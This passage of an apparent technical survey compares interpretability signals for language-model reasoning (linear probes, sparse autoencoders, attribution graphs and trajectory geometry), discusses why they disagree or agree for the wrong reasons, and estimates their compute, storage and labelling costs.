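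An outcome measure can miss a real effect. Removing one of the puzzle models' internal states at every update hardly changed the accuracy of individual tokens, but it reduced the rate of valid paths by 32.5%. A reasoning study could similarly miss an effect if it counted only changes in the final answer and not changes in the next step.

Whether the signals agree also depends on the layer. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was close to perfect at every layer, but interventions had most of their effect around layer 5, so the probe's accuracy could not have identified that layer. In part of another model, BAGEL, the information could be decoded only at certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect. Intervening on several directions at once would show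 whether one was too few.

The model may also represent a property that it has not yet learned to use. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before they become causal during training. It counts a representation as causal only if editing it along the probe's direction changes the answer more than matched controls do. Repeating the edit on later checkpoints of the same model would test this explanation.

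*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) has a useful design for distinguishing a missing representation from an unused one. It asks a model whether one event causes another, then reverses the two events. The probe's reading and the model's yes-or-no answer come from the same run, so different prompts cannot explain a disagreement between them. The researchers then remove the direction that carries the probe's signal, or swap the hidden state's value along it. If the probe is right but the model's answer is wrong, and the swap does not change that answer, the model probably has the information but does not use that direction to answer.

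### When a state has an effect but a probe fails

In the middle layers of the counting models, by contrast, patching the object tokens changed the answer even though probes could recover little information about the count. The tokens may carry something the model needs before it can count, such as which parts of the image belong to the same object. Patching between two images with the same number of objects but different layouts would test this, because the answer should stay the same if the tokens carry only the count.

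A probe can also fail because it has the wrong form. For example, a probe that computes a single weighted sum predicts digits poorly when the model arranges them in a circle, and a probe that reads only one token can miss information spread over several. Researchers can try a probe that reads an angle or several tokens, but they need a control task to check that the larger probe is not doing the computation itself.

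A probe and an intervention may disagree because the probe was applied at the wrong token. In the puzzles that Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the final answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after. A probe placed a few tokens too early would miss the informative token, which an intervention that replaces the whole sentence would include.

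Han and colleagues also tested whether their probe was sensitive enough by adding an artificial final-answer signal to the hidden states. The probe recovered it at a tenth of full strength. This makes it less likely that the probe was too insensitive, but only for signals like the one they added. In another experiment, their probe for the next name did not train reliably, and they do not treat its failure as evidence that the information was absent.

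### When a graph and a probe have different targets

A graph for the next token and a probe for correctness may disagree without either being wrong, because the features that produce a wrong number need not be the ones that indicate an error. At step 4 of the pencil trace, the graph could show why the model wrote "18", while the probe estimates whether "18" is right.

To test whether the target explains a disagreement, researchers can build a second graph for the probe's score at the same layer and token. If that graph and the token's graph contain different features, researchers can remove each graph's features in turn and compare the effects with those of removing random sets of the same size from the same layers.

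If the new graph still doesn't explain the probe's output, the dictionary may be missing what the probe reads, as it was for the cheating probe in Qwen3-8B. Running the probe on the reconstructed state tests for this. The information could also come from attention, which the graph holds fixed. Patching in attention weights from a matched run tests for that.

### When geometry follows length

Geometric signals partly measure how much the model has written, so they can disagree with probes. The norm also depends on length when researchers sum it over a trace. In Qwen3-8B, the total norm on AIME and GPQA was two to three times the total on GSM8K's school problems. Zhang, Ding and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer traces. A probe that reads one state doesn't sum over the trace, although it can still learn the state's position in it.

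When signals disagree, the first test is to compare traces of similar length or windows with the same number of tokens, because correcting for length can reverse a geometric result, as it did for directness in programming problems. If the disagreement remains, the signals may come from different stages of the process. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues' difficulty probes used states from the prompt, while the paths came from the reasoning that followed. A probe on states from the same window as the paths would be a fairer comparison.

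### Why agreement can be weak confirmation

Agreement between two signals is useful only if they don't usually make the same mistakes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 reasoning steps are wrong, and each of two detectors catches 80% of the wrong steps but also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| Steps flagged by | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 48 | 94 | 34% |
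| Both, with independent mistakes | 38 | 9 | 80% |
| Both, with identical mistakes | 48 | 94 | 34% |

If the two detectors make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing. Real pairs of signals will usually fall between these extremes, and shared labels, data or dictionaries move them closer to the last row.

Two signals trained on the same labels can both learn a flaw in those labels. A probe trained to find wrong steps might learn to find long ones, and so might a classifier trained on attribution graphs with the same labels. In Concept-Targeted Attribution, the probe and the graph are linked even more closely, because the graph explains the probe's own score. If the probe has learned the form of a question, an accurate graph will lead to features for that form. The comparison feature in the "reasoning" graphs may be an example. Inspecting the graph's features can expose the mistake, but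 the graph can't confirm that the probe's label is right.

Shared data causes a similar problem even without shared labels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues chose their reasoning features by comparing answers with and without reasoning, and found that the norm was also higher in answers with reasoning. But the two kinds of answers also differ in vocabulary, format and length. Both signals could respond to these differences, particularly since SAE features often respond to words that accompany reasoning. Testing both signals on short answers that require reasoning and long answers that do not would help show whether they track reasoning or these other differences.

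A few extremely large values in the hidden states could also affect both the norm and the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in which the direction of greatest variation bypasses the dictionary. Automatically written descriptions of the most important features became more accurate in several models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of classifiers trained on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average. Repeating the norm comparison with these SAEs would show how much of the agreement depends on that direction.

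When two signals share a dictionary, neither can detect what the dictionary leaves out. If a transcoder merges "subtraction" and "the number 5" into one feature, a graph will show that feature contributing to the answer, and removing it will change the answer. Both results will seem to support whichever name the researchers gave the feature. A separately trained dictionary, or a patch that changes the operation but keeps the number, could reveal the mistake.

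## What each signal costs to compute

Checking one signal against another requires computing both, and some take far more computation than others. A linear probe adds almost no computation to running a model, whereas the transcoders used to build an attribution graph can be larger than the model itself. The table compares the four signals for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. We assume dictionaries with 131,072 features per layer, of which 128 are active on each token.

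| Cost | Linear probe | SAE features | Attribution graph | Trajectory geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off training | 4,097 numbers to fit | 1.1 billion numbers per layer | 34 billion numbers, or 301 billion with cross-layer transcoders | None |
| Labelled data | For every property and model | Only to link features to a property | Only to train a classifier on the graphs | Only to link a measure to a property |
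| Computation per step | 4,096 multiplications | 537 million multiplications per token and layer | Thousands of backward passes | About 4,096 multiplications per move |
| Storage per step | 8 KB for one hidden state | Under 1 KB per token and layer for the active features | About 0.1 GB for 7,500 nodes, before pruning | A few earlier states and running totals |
| Human interpretation | Choosing labels and controls | Naming features | About two hours per graph by hand | Choosing a path and correcting for length |

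### Computation for one token

A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about 8 billion per token for this model. A probe takes 4,096 multiplications, about a two-millionth as many. Measuring the distance between two states takes 4,096 subtractions and 4,096 multiplications.

An SAE encoder computes a weighted sum for every feature:

131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million multiplications

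Running an encoder at one layer takes about 7% as many multiplications as a forward pass. Running one at each of the 32 layers would take 17 billion, about twice as many as a forward pass, so the total computation would roughly triple. Rebuilding a layer's state from 128 active features adds only 0.5 million multiplications if the software skips the inactive features.

Researchers who want to follow a few known features can skip most of the encoder too. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each feature's activation depends only on its own score, so computing twenty features takes about 82,000 multiplications. This shortcut doesn't work with TopK, which has to compare all the scores.

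Kim and colleagues measured running times on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A forward pass over the text up to the end of a step took 118 ms on average. Returning the attention weights and averaging them over heads added 14.6 ms, and computing the curvature of the attention graph took 6.8 ms. Using curvature therefore added about 21 ms, or 18%, to the forward pass. Scoring a step with their version of ReProbe, the transformer probe, took at most 1.1 ms. They timed random inputs of realistic lengths, so these figures don't include delays from checking steps while a model writes.

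Memory was a tighter limit than time, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, texts of more than about 1,500 tokens could exceed the card's memory. This affected only 2% of the steps, but reasoning traces are often much longer than these solutions. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, storing all the attention weights for a 10,000-token trace at two bytes each would take about 205 GB. Software would have to process the layers one at a time or keep only part of each attention matrix.

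### Training a dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. These estimates fit a common rule of about six arithmetic operations per trained parameter per token, if the GPU runs at half its maximum speed. The next table applies this rule to the 8-billion-parameter example, with 1 billion training tokens.

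| Dictionary | Numbers to train | Memory at two bytes each | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at one layer | 1.1 billion | 2.1 GB | 4 |
| SAE or per-layer transcoder at all 32 layers | 34 billion | 69 GB | 114 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 301 billion | 601 GB | about 1,000 |

Running the language model to collect the training data would add about nine hours. The cross-layer transcoder is so much larger because each feature needs an output direction for every layer it writes to, an average of 16.5 directions instead of one. Skipping inactive features during training could reduce the computation considerably, but it would not reduce the memory required.

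An actual training run used a similar amount of compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 1 million features for Llama-3.2-1B. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

The amount of training data varies widely. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens. Li lists several public SAEs for the tiny Pythia-70M that used 8.2 billion tokens, but also trained SAEs on only 200 million activations, and these reconstructed the hidden states about as well. Li's SAEs could use 32 features per token instead of 16, which makes reconstruction easier, so the extra data wasn't necessarily wasted.

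The training data can also take up a lot of space. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 1 billion tokens requires more than 130 TB. Draye and colleagues reduced the data for their run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them.

Researchers can avoid storing activations by computing them as needed and then discarding them, but the transcoder then trains on tokens in their original order, or shuffled only within a small buffer. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but had little effect on final performance. The two groups used different models and training methods, so a team with little storage would need to test the effect for itself.

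### What released dictionaries save

Researchers can skip this training if someone has already released a suitable dictionary. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for building attribution graphs, lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It also lists cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhao and colleagues released their transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

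A free dictionary still takes up memory. In the example, the per-layer transcoders need 69 GB, while the model needs only 16 GB. Hanna and colleagues therefore designed their tool to keep the transcoders' decoders on disk and load them as needed. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

A released dictionary may also fit reasoning poorly. The reasoning features that Galichin and colleagues identified appeared only after further training, which would use some of the compute that a released dictionary saves.

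If no suitable dictionary exists, researchers must train one, and the total compute per graph depends on how many graphs they build with it. Over 10,000 graphs, training the per-layer transcoders in the example would add 41 GPU-seconds per graph, and training the cross-layer transcoder would add about six GPU-minutes. For a single case study, training would account for almost all the compute.

*ADAG* (2026) avoids training a dictionary by building graphs from the model's own neurons. It traced 10,000 mathematics prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four H100s, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues agree that graphs of neurons can be useful, but found that cross-layer transcoders are easier to interpret, by enough to justify the extra compute.

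### Building one graph

Backward passes take the most compute in building a graph. Each pass calculates how earlier nodes contribute to one later node, and without a limit, the tool needs one pass for every active feature. The example has 128 × 32 = 4,096 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 410,000. A full table of the edges between them would take about 336 GB at two bytes per edge.

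Researchers therefore trace only the most influential features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces at most 7,500, which would reduce the table of edges in the example to about 0.1 GB. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which builds graphs for steps in computer code, keeps at most 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, a length limit that would exclude most long reasoning traces. Lindsey and colleagues describe extending graphs to thousands of tokens as an open problem.

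Published running times range from seconds to many minutes, depending on the model, the hardware and what the timing includes. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a web service that returns a graph for a short Gemma-2-2B prompt in a few seconds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 14 to 24 minutes on one L4, a smaller data-centre GPU, but that time includes running related prompts and grouping the features. Its largest set of intervention tests took another 17 hours on eight H100s.

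A trace of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, would need 144 graphs if researchers built one for the last token of each sentence. Building them would take 21 minutes of GPU time at 8.6 seconds per graph, or 34 to 58 hours at 14 to 24 minutes per graph. Both totals are probably too low because the per-graph times come from short prompts, and the later sentences of a trace have thousands of tokens before them.

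Zhao and colleagues describe Circuit-based Reasoning Verification as "too computationally intensive" to be a practical verifier, even though it detected errors best in their tests. They present it as a scientific instrument for studying why a model fails. A developer could compute a graph for each of a few important failures, but computing one for every step of every answer would be much harder to justify.

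Predicting an intervention's effect with a graph can also take longer than running the intervention. Li timed 48 interventions at one token of Pythia-70M, scaling each of 16 active features by three different amounts. Recomputing the next layer exactly took 2.93 ms on an A100 GPU, compared with 10.3 ms for the margin graph, which predicts which features will switch on or off. The margin graph first became faster at 192 interventions on an Apple M4, but on the A100 it was still slower at 768, the largest number tested. These graphs cover only one layer of a very small model, so the comparison could differ for a graph of a full model. But researchers who want to know the effect of a few interventions should first check how long it takes to run them.

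### Storing traces

Saving every hidden state in a 10,000-token trace from the example model takes

10,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 GB

Saving one state per step at a single layer would take only 1.2 MB for 144 steps. A middle option is to save the active SAE features at every layer, which takes about 0.25 GB with four bytes for each feature's index and two for its activation. This loses whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

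Gjølbye and colleagues reduced storage by saving only five layers and every tenth token. For a 32-layer model, this shrinks the record of a 10,000-token trace by a factor of 64, from 2.6 GB to about 41 MB. Their public archive still takes up about 3 TB because it covers 11 models and 1,500 problems, usually with five runs of each model per problem. The same space would hold only about 1,100 traces saved in full.

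Sampling every tenth token limits what other researchers can do with the archive. The sample suits measures of the path across tokens, but it will contain the last token of a step only about one time in ten. Anyone who wants to train a last-token probe would usually have to run the saved text through the model again.

### Labels and human time

Labelling steps can take far more work than running a probe on them. Zhao and colleagues could not use existing sets of labelled solutions because they needed the internal states of their own model as it wrote. They used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the steps, which needs about nine times as much computation per token as the 8-billion-parameter model. To check the Boolean and arithmetic steps by program, they also had to prompt the smaller model again after each step. Four of the researchers then labelled about 700 steps by hand to check the judge. A classifier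 trained on graphs needs the same kind of labels as a probe, and it also needs transcoders.

Naming an SAE's features is also slow. At one minute each, naming all 131,072 would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, so researchers read only the most relevant features or have a language model write the descriptions. Draye and colleagues' software automates much of this work. It searches about 10 million tokens for the passages that most activate each feature, then prepares prompts for a language model.

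Reading the 144 graphs in the earlier example by hand would take one person about seven weeks at two hours per graph. *ADAG* automates the grouping and descriptions, but its graph for the capital of Texas includes many weak groups named after other states and their cities. A researcher would still have to check which groups matter.

### Running during generation

A probe or an SAE at one layer can easily run while the model is generating text. Path length and turning angles need only the last few states and a running total. Directness also needs the first state of the trace. However, the length correction that Gjølbye and colleagues use depends on the final number of tokens, which isn't known until generation ends. A live monitor could instead compare windows with the same number of tokens.

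Attention-based measures can also run during generation if there is enough memory. Kim and colleagues point out that a step's attention graph is complete as soon as the model has written the step, because later tokens can't change how earlier ones attended. They suggest using the attention-based score to reject a suspicious step and generate another before the model continues.

Attribution graphs are too slow to build for every step as the model writes. Running a probe on every step and building graphs only for the steps it flags would take less compute. If the probe flagged 14% of steps, as the detectors in the earlier example did, researchers would build about a seventh as many graphs. But they would have no graphs for the errors the probe missed, so they should also build some for a random sample of unflagged steps.
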